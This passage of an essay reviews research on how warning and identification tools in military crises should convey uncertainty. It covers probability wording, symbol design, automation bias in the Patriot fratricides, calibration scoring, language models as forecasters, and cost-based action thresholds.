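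Dhami's (2018) *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* describes a 2008 study in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for probabilities. Each analyst listed about eight, and together they listed 170 different phrases. Dhami adds that neither the American nor the British official scale was based on evidence of how people use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from people's own interpretations, and readers understood these better than the official ones.

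### Printing the number beside the word

A simpler remedy is to show the number. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of doing this. They had 924 people read sentences containing the seven American phrases and say what probability they thought each phrase meant. One group saw the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click to open the whole scale, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth had no help.

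With no help, people's interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets raised this to 66%, while neither the link nor the hovering text helped much. David Budescu and colleagues found a similar benefit from printed numbers in a 2014 study that tested sentences from climate reports on people in 24 countries. So a warning screen that explains its labels only in a help menu is unlikely to help much. Even with the range in front of them, people misinterpreted the labels about a third of the time, perhaps because they kept their own idea of what "very unlikely" means.

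A tool that has calculated a probability can also print the number. "Unlikely (20–45%)" covers contacts at both 21% and 44%, though the second is about twice as likely to be hostile. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts to bands like those of the official scales made them less accurate, which shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions carried information.

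### Do numbers make officials reckless?

The usual objection to numeric probabilities is that they look more scientific than the judgement behind them. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. If the objection is right, officials who see numbers should be quicker to approve risky action, or at least less inclined to wait for more evidence.

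Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Some participants read the odds in words and others in percentages. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered average support for acting by 0.45 points. Among 208 officials at the National War College, the drop was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. A separate group of 199 officials read only the middling-odds version of the hostage rescue. Numbers cut their support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The War College group had reacted to that version in much the same way.

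Numbers did not make anyone reckless. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that they make decision-makers more cautious, but for officials this rests mainly on one hostage scenario. The wording of that scenario could explain the result. In the version with words, the raid was "unlikely" to hurt innocent civilians, and in the version with numbers the chance was 35%. Most of Wark's respondents took "unlikely" to mean about 20%. If the officials did too, those who saw numbers were reading about a more dangerous raid. They could also calculate the overall chance of success, which the others could not. The hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in the building, and if they were, a rescue was "very likely" (80%) to succeed. The words sound promising, but the overall chance of success was 52%.

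In a second experiment, officials and members of the public used either percentages or seven phrases to estimate the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. The officials' average squared error was 14% higher with percentages, because people who could choose any number chose extreme ones too often. Among the more accurate half of the participants, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may reduce the problem, since *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of it significantly improved officials' judgements.

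Dhami cites Canadian analysts who avoided numbers because they found it hard to put a figure on a one-off event, feared that a figure would mislead, and worried that managers would use it to score their performance. The first two worries are reasonable, and a tool can partly address them by showing what the figure is based on and by rounding it, since a figure like 31.4% is more precise than an analyst can defend. The third is a good reason for a minister to insist on numbers, because an analyst who wrote "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

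### Symbols that show doubt

A ship's crew watches symbols more than it reads sentences, so much of the research on identity concerns how a symbol should look when the identification is uncertain. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, drew radar symbols that blended from friendly to hostile, or broke up as the identification became less certain. In their first study, participants easily put the symbols in the intended order. In the second, three groups identified contacts in a simulated radar task. One group saw degraded symbols, another saw degraded symbols with a probability printed beside them, and the third saw ordinary symbols with the probability. The group with only degraded symbols did as well as the others on some measures and better on the rest.

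That is good evidence that people can read a probability from a picture. But Finger and Bisantz gave their participants a choice between two identities, so one scale from friendly to hostile was enough. A captain could not tell from a half-faded symbol whether the doubt was about the aircraft's type or its owner, or whether the 50% was well founded or just the default figure for a single radar echo.

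Riveiro and colleagues (2014) studied 22 experienced air traffic operators in *Effects of Visualizing Uncertainty on Decision-Making in a Target Identification Scenario*. Operators who could see how uncertain the sensor data were needed fewer attempts to settle on an identity, but they also labelled more contacts hostile or suspect. The researchers regarded this as erring on the side of safety. That is true if the main danger is missing an attacker, but not if it is shooting down an airliner, as happened with Iran Air 655. Showing uncertainty can evidently make people more suspicious, so a navy that adopts such a display should count airliners wrongly labelled as threats as well as missed attackers.

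A Canadian military research project studied a rifle-mounted aid that sends a coded query to whoever the soldier aims at. A friend with a working transponder answers. The aid labels anyone else "unknown", which is as ambiguous as an aircraft that doesn't reply. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, with and without the aid. The aid was more reliable in some sessions than in others, and the experimenters told only half the participants how reliable it was.

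The informed half adjusted better: they were more willing to treat "unknown" as hostile when the aid was more reliable and less willing when it was less reliable. The experiment also measured participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability separately from their trust in it. Participants who thought the aid more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Belief by itself did not predict reliance, so officers who know a tool's error rate may still rely on it according to how much they trust it.

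Telling soldiers the aid's error rate in a briefing is of little use if the rate changes during the day, for example because more friendly units without transponders arrive. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore tested four displays that kept the aid's reliability current, showing it as a pie chart or a mesh of random dots, either as part of the aid's signal or separately from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability was part of the signal, which also means that a soldier with a second to decide doesn't have to look in two places. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, which sums up the Canadian project, adds that a graphic that visibly degraded also made people better at telling friend from enemy.

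Few of these experiments used soldiers. One that did, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had twelve military police fire live rounds while wearing darkened goggles and using an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a significant difference, but twelve people are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely.

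### Confidence that changes from case to case

An average error rate, like the average guarantee for sets of labels, may not hold for the contact on the screen now. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested showing users the software's confidence in its current judgement instead. Thirty flying instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator while ice built up on the aircraft. Software detected the icing and advised them on how to handle it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continuously.

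The second group stalled less often, was more likely to reverse a first response that did not work, and estimated the software's accuracy better. Because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task, this is some of the best evidence for showing confidence case by case. But a pilot who has misjudged the ice can feel the aircraft responding badly and try something else, an option a captain does not have after firing a missile.

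Later results are less encouraging. In laboratory work on automated advice, people relied less on advice that came with low confidence, but they also worked more slowly, and their results were no better overall. Showing people the reasoning behind the advice did help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether adding feedback meant to correct people's trust would help further, and found that it did not. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people see when to trust a model but did not improve their decisions, possibly because the people in that study knew little that the model did not and were also guessing when it was unsure. A display of low confidence is useful only if the officer has a better source of information, such as a second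 sensor or a radio call.

The way an assistant built on a language model phrases its doubt may affect how much people trust it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, with answers from a search assistant that was sometimes wrong. When some answers, both right and wrong, opened with first-person doubt, people agreed with the assistant less and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Intelligence reports normally use the impersonal style, so a planning assistant that imitates them may leave its readers too trusting, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with intelligence officers.

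### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice despite having better evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both with students flying a simple simulator. Students without an automated monitor noticed 97% of certain events, while students with one noticed only 59% of the same events when the monitor failed to point them out. When the monitor gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were always right.

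Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for the same tendency in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After practising, participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

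The experiment cannot show that a short course on AI is worse than none, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. Describing an adviser as highly competent affected how much people relied on it, whether the adviser was human or AI. This finding is firmer because the experimenters varied the description themselves. A supplier's claim in a training manual could have the same effect.

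The American Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the standard military case. On 23 March, one of them shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the software's definition of one. The Patriot crew queried the contact and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. On 2 April, Patriot crews mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and fired, killing the pilot.

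A Defense Science Board review in 2005 concluded that the Patriot batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control and the displays to be changed accordingly. It noted that the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If even one friendly flight in a thousand had met the software's criteria for a missile, there would have been about 41 false targets.

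"Automation bias" only partly describes what the crew that shot down the Tornado did. They accepted the software's missile label without asking how often a friendly aircraft would be given it. But the inquiry thought the software's definition of a missile was far too broad, because its designers had based it on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to use. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against and no easy way to find out what else was flying. A display reading "flight path fits a missile; also fits a fast aircraft descending; no friendly traffic data available" would at least have shown the crew what information was missing.

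### Neglect after false alarms

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were genuine and three-quarters when 75% were. Matching is usually a poor strategy. If the students could not tell real alarms from false ones, those who answered a quarter of them missed about three-quarters of the real events and still wasted effort on false ones. Someone who can't tell the alarms apart should answer all of them if a miss would be harmful enough, and otherwise none.

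Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined nearly 500 collision warnings at five American control centres and found that almost half were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no sign that they ignored the real ones or reacted to them late. They could see the aircraft on their own screens, and had often begun to separate them before the warning sounded. The students in 1995 had no such check. People seem to learn to ignore warnings when many are false and they have no other evidence to go on.

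Showing the operator the evidence behind an alarm is therefore a remedy for both neglect and automation bias. Another is to grade the alarm, so that a weak match sounds different from a strong one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without adding to their work. Grading also preserves weak signals that a simple alarm would have to suppress, but it will fail if every alarm in a crisis gets the top grade.

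### From the laboratory to a crisis

Many participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. This may matter less than it seems, because officials and the public responded in broadly similar ways to the invented proposals in the 2017 experiments, though the officials reacted less strongly. A bigger difference between the experiments and real crises is the share of targets that are hostile. That share is large in a typical laboratory task, because participants would otherwise wait days to see a hostile target. In Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile. A display that works well when half the contacts are hostile might regularly raise false suspicions when almost none are.

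Experimenters also know their aid's error rate because they programmed it, so Wang and colleagues could truthfully tell participants how reliable "unknown" was. No navy knows that figure for the first day of a war against an enemy it has not fought. An officer who trusted a displayed reliability of 80% the way the Canadian participants did would be relying on a peacetime estimate.

None of these experiments included an opponent who was trying to exploit the display. An adversary who knew that symbols fade when the software is unsure would try to make it show him as a solid friendly symbol, and users who had learned to relax at solid symbols would be easier to deceive. Or he could send over hundreds of ambiguous drones until every symbol was faded and the crew stopped noticing the fading.

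| Display choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Probability range in brackets beside the word | Supported for understanding; little evidence on decisions |
| Scale behind a link or hovering text | Tested, with little benefit |
| Telling users the aid's reliability | Supported in small experiments where the rate was known |
| Reliability built into the identity signal | Supported in the laboratory |
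| Faded or blended symbols | Mixed: easy to read, but showing uncertainty may increase suspicion |
| Confidence updated for each case | Mixed: pilots did better, later participants mostly did not |
| Percentages in place of words for officials | Mixed: no sign of recklessness, uncertain gain in caution |
| Separate entries for type, owner and intent, with room for "something else" | Apparently untested |
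| Any of these against a deceiving opponent | Apparently untested |

Comprehension results probably carry over best, since a captain reads "unlikely (20–45%)" much as anyone else does. The untested choices matter most in a crisis, and armed forces could test them for less than the software costs. A navy that already runs exercises could give half its crews the separate entries and the other half a single label, then send mostly harmless traffic past them for a week. A team of its own officers who had studied both screens could then try to get one attacker past the crews and trick them into shooting down one airliner in the exercise.

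## Calibration: whether stated confidence can be believed

An exercise like that would also show whether the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 contacts a 30% chance of being hostile, about 30 will be hostile. A single contact cannot test the figure, because a 30% chance is consistent with either result.

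### How to score a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer subtracts the outcome from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

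The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. An officer who believes there is a 70% chance that a contact will turn back gets the best expected score by reporting 70%.

| She reports | Score if it turns back | Score if it does not | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
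| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the navy averaged the differences between stated confidence and outcome without squaring them, an officer who was 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming 100%, so officers who cared about their scores would learn to exaggerate. The navy also needs a rule for missing answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test for language models, scores a refusal as a random guess, because leaving refusals out would improve the score of any model that refused the hard questions. A warning tool that abstains on difficult contacts would benefit in the same way if its abstentions were left out.

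A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. Suppose 20 of 100 contacts are hostile. One tool gives every contact a 20% chance of being hostile. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but it doesn't help the captain decide which contacts to watch. Another tool gives 90% to each hostile contact and 60% to each harmless one. It scores 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time, but it separates the two groups perfectly. Anyone who has its record can correct it by reading "60%" as harmless. The first tool can't be corrected this way because it gives every contact the same probability.

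*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a milder case of the second kind. A language model picked 87 unsolved problems in geometry and gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was a poor 0.351, but it had rated solved problems above unsolved ones about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A captain could use a tool like that to decide which contact to check first, but it would be dangerous to rely on its percentages when deciding whether to fire.

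### Officials who are too sure

Friedman's survey of officials is the largest public test of how well people in national security judge probabilities. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners took it at four military colleges. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

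Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

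The officials' estimates were further off at 90% than at 10%, which suggests that they were too ready to believe what they read. But a survey with many plausible falsehoods would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and chose at random which version each official saw. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

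That is strong evidence, because only the wording differed between the groups. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever claim they are given. Either way, an officer asked "How likely is this contact to be hostile?" will probably judge hostility more likely than one asked how likely the contact is to be harmless. Software can avoid this by having officers rate all the explanations together and requiring the answers to add up to 100%.

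Before answering, a randomly chosen group of the officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing this. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from being less certain. That is a useful gain for so little effort, though the trained group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

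These were quick answers with nothing at stake, and most were about facts rather than predictions. Overconfidence was greater on the 2,546 judgements that were forecasts, but that may be because those questions were harder.

### Analysts who are not sure enough

Canadian intelligence forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted these numbers. They were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the probability every time would have scored 0.240.

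The analysts were underconfident, especially about difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by raising the odds in each forecast to the power of 2.2. This changes a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to 92% (odds of about 11 to 1). The correction reduced the typical gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

The record is missing some of the judgements that matter most in a crisis. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score, although counting them as partly right raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which include estimates of a rival's conditional plans, and judgements about the causes of past or current events, which include claims about who was behind an intrusion. Together these made up 40% of the analysts' judgements, and nobody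 has checked whether the analysts were as good at them.

Both results can be true because the two groups worked under different conditions. The Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, often after consulting colleagues, and knew that sceptical officials would read it. Friedman thinks that an organisation like this may overcorrect for its members' overconfidence, and the analysts' extra caution on important questions fits this. Differences in the questions may also have contributed, since the analysts wrote about countries they had studied for years, whereas the officials had to answer whatever the survey asked. Nobody has given the same people both tasks, so it is impossible to say how much each factor matters.

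An officer working alone with a minute to decide is more like the survey's respondents than the analysts in the Canadian office. If a designer applied the Canadian correction to that officer's judgements, a stated 90% that should have been 58% would become 99%. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies against copying the correction before studying their own forecasts. Few agencies could do such a study at present. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate they are.

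### Language models as forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, on a well-known test called ForecastBench. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

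Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.15 to 0.20 as a typical score for superforecasters, about twice their score on ForecastBench. A navy can therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's advertised "Brier score of 0.1" unless the supplier also gives the score of a simple baseline on the same questions.

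The leading system on ForecastBench searches for current information and combines several models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without such help, giving them only the text of 3,000 questions from a betting market. On questions that arose after the models were trained, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and Li and colleagues expect that internet access would have helped. A planning assistant on a ship that has lost its data link would be in much the same position as the models in this test.

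Only 34 of those questions were about geopolitics. Opus 4.6 scored worse on them than Opus 4.1 (0.229 against 0.102), but four or five confident mistakes would account for the whole difference. The models also tended to make errors on the same questions, so a staff that uses a second model to check the first does not get an independent opinion. Some of the errors resemble those of the officials. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) overstated the chance that events would happen, and events they rated at about 50% usually happened less than half the time.

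Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two older models on whether deaths in a country's conflict would rise by more than 30% over the next month. Llama 3.3 predicted such a rise in all 210 cases from seven countries that English-language media rarely cover, and was wrong in 157. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in each of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023, but was still right 96% of the time because escalation was so rare there. A simple statistical model caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

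The comparison was not quite fair, because the statistical model had recent death figures and the language models had only the country and the date. When Nemkova gave the language models recent counts of violent events, they mostly did worse, but these were not the death figures the statistical model used. The experiment therefore shows that it is unwise to rely on a language model's stored knowledge of a country, but it is less clear how well a language model would use good data.

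Many claims that machines forecast better than people come from tests on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, discounts them because the answers can leak into the test, for instance when a web search returns a later article. It is safer to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### Stated and internal confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word. Researchers can treat those probabilities as a measure of the model's internal confidence in an answer, or ask it to write down a percentage. People who use an assistant normally see only the written percentage. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures and found that they differ in important cases.

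A model's written confidence may partly measure how committed it is to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), eight models answered questions, gave their confidence, and then had the chance to withdraw each answer. Their written confidence predicted whether they would keep an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When an analyst reads "90% confident" in a summary, the figure therefore mainly indicates that the model would keep its answer if given the chance to withdraw it.

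A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states in writing. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, almost unrelated to the signal behind the written figure. Adjusting the models so that the written figure followed the accurate signal substantially reduced the error. A ministry that rents a commercial model may have no access to its internal workings and would then have to rely on the supplier to make this adjustment. The ministry would also need to check the results itself, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the tester's method of comparison can affect which kind of confidence looks better calibrated.

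Further training can improve or worsen a model's calibration. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, often raises stated confidence without reliably improving calibration. Small models are especially poorly calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that report near-total confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The researchers tried to correct this in one of the models through training, but the attempt failed the test they had set in advance.

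Training on outcomes has worked better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models that learned from the results of past research projects improved their Brier scores from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21. A simpler method corrects the model's figures afterwards, without retraining it, using a curve fitted to past results. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a system whose score on 177 questions improved this way from 0.0999 to 0.0934, moving it from just behind a human crowd to just ahead. Both methods need many known outcomes, which are much scarcer for surprise attacks than for research projects.

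### How conflict forecasters score themselves

VIEWS, a research project in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) notes that most earlier forecasts in this field gave a single number with no measure of uncertainty. VIEWS instead invited research teams to submit a large sample of possible death tolls for each place and month. If 200 of 1,000 sampled tolls are above zero, the forecast gives a 20% chance of at least one death. One team's paper, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), reports that the teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and that VIEWS kept them sealed until it knew the outcomes for the following twelve months.

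*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the three scores that VIEWS uses. The main one, the continuous ranked probability score, works like a Brier score applied to every possible death toll at once, and lower is better. A forecast split evenly between no deaths and 100 deaths scores 25 whichever happens. A forecast of exactly 100 deaths scores 0 if it is right and 100 if nobody dies, so a forecaster who is undecided between the two outcomes does better on average by giving the split forecast. The interval score rewards narrow ranges but penalises results that fall outside them.

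The ignorance score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, is the most relevant score for rare disasters. Suppose one tool puts the chance of an attack at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the attack happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their basic logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10.0. A navy that used only the Brier score would have little reason to prefer the tool that gave the attack ten times the probability.

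VIEWS also compares each model with a baseline called "conflictology", which forecasts by drawing at random from a place's own recent history. A model that can't beat this baseline adds no predictive value. Makers of warning tools could adopt both the locked forecasts and the baseline, even for secret work, because an agency can lock away classified forecasts as easily as public ones.

### Too few attacks to count

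Suppose a tool puts the chance of an attack at 1% in each of 50 crises, and no attack comes. That result fits the forecast, but if the true chance were 5%, 50 crises would still pass without an attack about 8% of the time. To rule out a chance above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, a navy would need about 300 crises without an attack. No navy will see 300 comparable crises, and the tool, the opponent and the weapons would all have changed long before then.

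Even the outcomes are hard to record. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on questions about an ongoing war. Some events had partly happened when the scoring period ended, and a longer or shorter period could have changed the right answers.

An opponent can also deliberately make a well-calibrated tool inaccurate. Suppose the tool gives 200 contacts a year a 5% chance of being hostile, and ten of them prove hostile, as predicted. If the opponent works out what earns that rating and sends ten more attackers that fit it, the hostile share of that group rises to nearly 10%. The opponent has strong reason to imitate contacts rated as safe, so the tool's calibration will fail first where the crew is least watchful.

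Designers therefore have to rely on substitutes. Exercises are the most useful, because the navy knows which contacts were hostile. However, half the contacts in an exercise might be hostile, compared with far fewer at sea. If 80% of the contacts that a tool rates at 80% in such an exercise turn out to be hostile, the evidence behind that rating multiplies the odds of hostility by 4. In waters where 2% of aircraft are hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 7.5%. Exercise results therefore justify having the tool display how far its evidence shifts the odds, at least against officers playing the enemy, but not having it display the same percentages at sea.

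Checking calibration also takes many contacts. If a perfectly calibrated tool rates 25 contacts as 90% likely to be hostile, anywhere from 78% to 100% of them could easily prove hostile. Friedman makes a similar point about wargames, which would have to include a very large number of probability judgements before anyone could score the players.

Near-misses and false alarms show how a system fails and how often. None of NORAD's 147 possible threats was an attack, which suggests that fewer than about 2% of such detections are attacks. Because no real attacks occurred, the record cannot show how many the sensors would have missed. A tool with this kind of history can report its false-alarm rate but has no basis for reporting a detection rate.

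Designers can also calibrate a tool on related events that happen often, such as border skirmishes or violent protests, but the correction may not transfer to rarer events. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested models that sorted reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. The models' probabilities were misleading until the researchers recalibrated them, which reduced the Brier score by an average of 17% for Nigeria and 27% for Cameroon. If two neighbouring countries need different corrections, a correction learned from skirmishes may fit an invasion badly.

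Small predictions about the same opponent, such as whether tonight's patrol will turn back before the boundary line, would be a better test of the tool's stated confidence. A navy could collect dozens of these in a month and check each one the next morning. The results would support a claim about the tool's calibration on the opponent's routine behaviour. But an opponent who is planning a surprise will try to keep his routine normal, so a good score on patrols is weak evidence that the tool's confidence can be believed when he attacks.

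When there are no past events to count, a designer can ask experts for an estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models as substitutes for human experts in estimating risks. Human expert panels differed from one another by 16.6 percentage points on the same estimates. Changing the models' assigned roles moved their estimates by only two or three points. As with asking one model five times, this agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. This should help reduce the overconfidence that Friedman found, although an expert who is well calibrated about troop numbers may still be wrong about an unprecedented war.

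When a figure comes from expert judgment, a tool can justifiably report what the experts think and how much they disagree. A warning of "8% chance of attack" might combine a likelihood ratio from 400 exercise contacts with starting odds from six specialists, and no exercise can test those starting odds.

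## Recommendation: from an estimate to a proposed response

A captain who reads "8% chance of attack" still has to decide what to do. Some tools also propose a response, which requires a judgement, which no sensor can supply, about how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose two tools both give an 8% chance, but one is set to count a missed attack as three times as bad as a wrongful shot and the other as thirty times as bad. The first will recommend holding fire and the second firing.

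### The action threshold

Suppose the captain has only two options, to fire or to hold fire. Let A be the cost of firing at a harmless contact and B the cost of holding fire against an attacker. The costs can include deaths, damage and the risk of war, as long as both use the same units. If p is the probability that the contact will attack, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because it is a mistake only when the contact is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × B. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when

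p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B).

The action threshold is A / (A + B). If A is 100 and B is 300, the threshold is 100 / 400, or 25%. Losses of 1 and 3 would give the same threshold, since only the ratio matters. If the losses were swapped, the threshold would be 75%.

B is the loss that firing would prevent, which may be less than the total damage from an attack. If the ship's missiles stop only half of attackers, firing prevents only half the damage, so B falls from 300 to 150 and the threshold rises to 40%. A tool that overestimates how often the missiles stop an attacker will recommend firing too readily, even if its estimate of the probability that the contact is attacking is well calibrated.

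### Who sets the costs

Any tool that recommends a response has a ratio of A to B built in, even if nobody wrote it down. An engineer who programs a tool to recommend firing when the probability of an attack is above 10% has decided that missing an attack is nine times as bad as shooting at a harmless contact. In a language model, the ratio comes from the training and the instructions, and perhaps nobody chose it.

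Hiding the ratio misleads the officer who reads the recommendation. "Recommended: engage" sounds as though the contact is probably hostile, but if the threshold is 25% and the estimate is 30%, seven in ten contacts like this one are harmless. The officer may also lean further toward engaging to be safe, and so count the risk of a missed attack twice, because he doesn't know that the tool already weights a missed attack three times as heavily as a wrongful shot.

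The choice of ratio is political because the two mistakes harm different people. Sailors die if the captain wrongly holds fire, passengers die if he wrongly fires, and either mistake could start a war. Governments already roughly set the ratio through rules of engagement. When the US Navy told captains after the attack on the Stark that they need not wait to be shot at, it in effect lowered the threshold for firing. The tool's supplier should not choose the ratio. It makes sense for a government to choose a default before a crisis and let the captain change it, with the tool recording the change.

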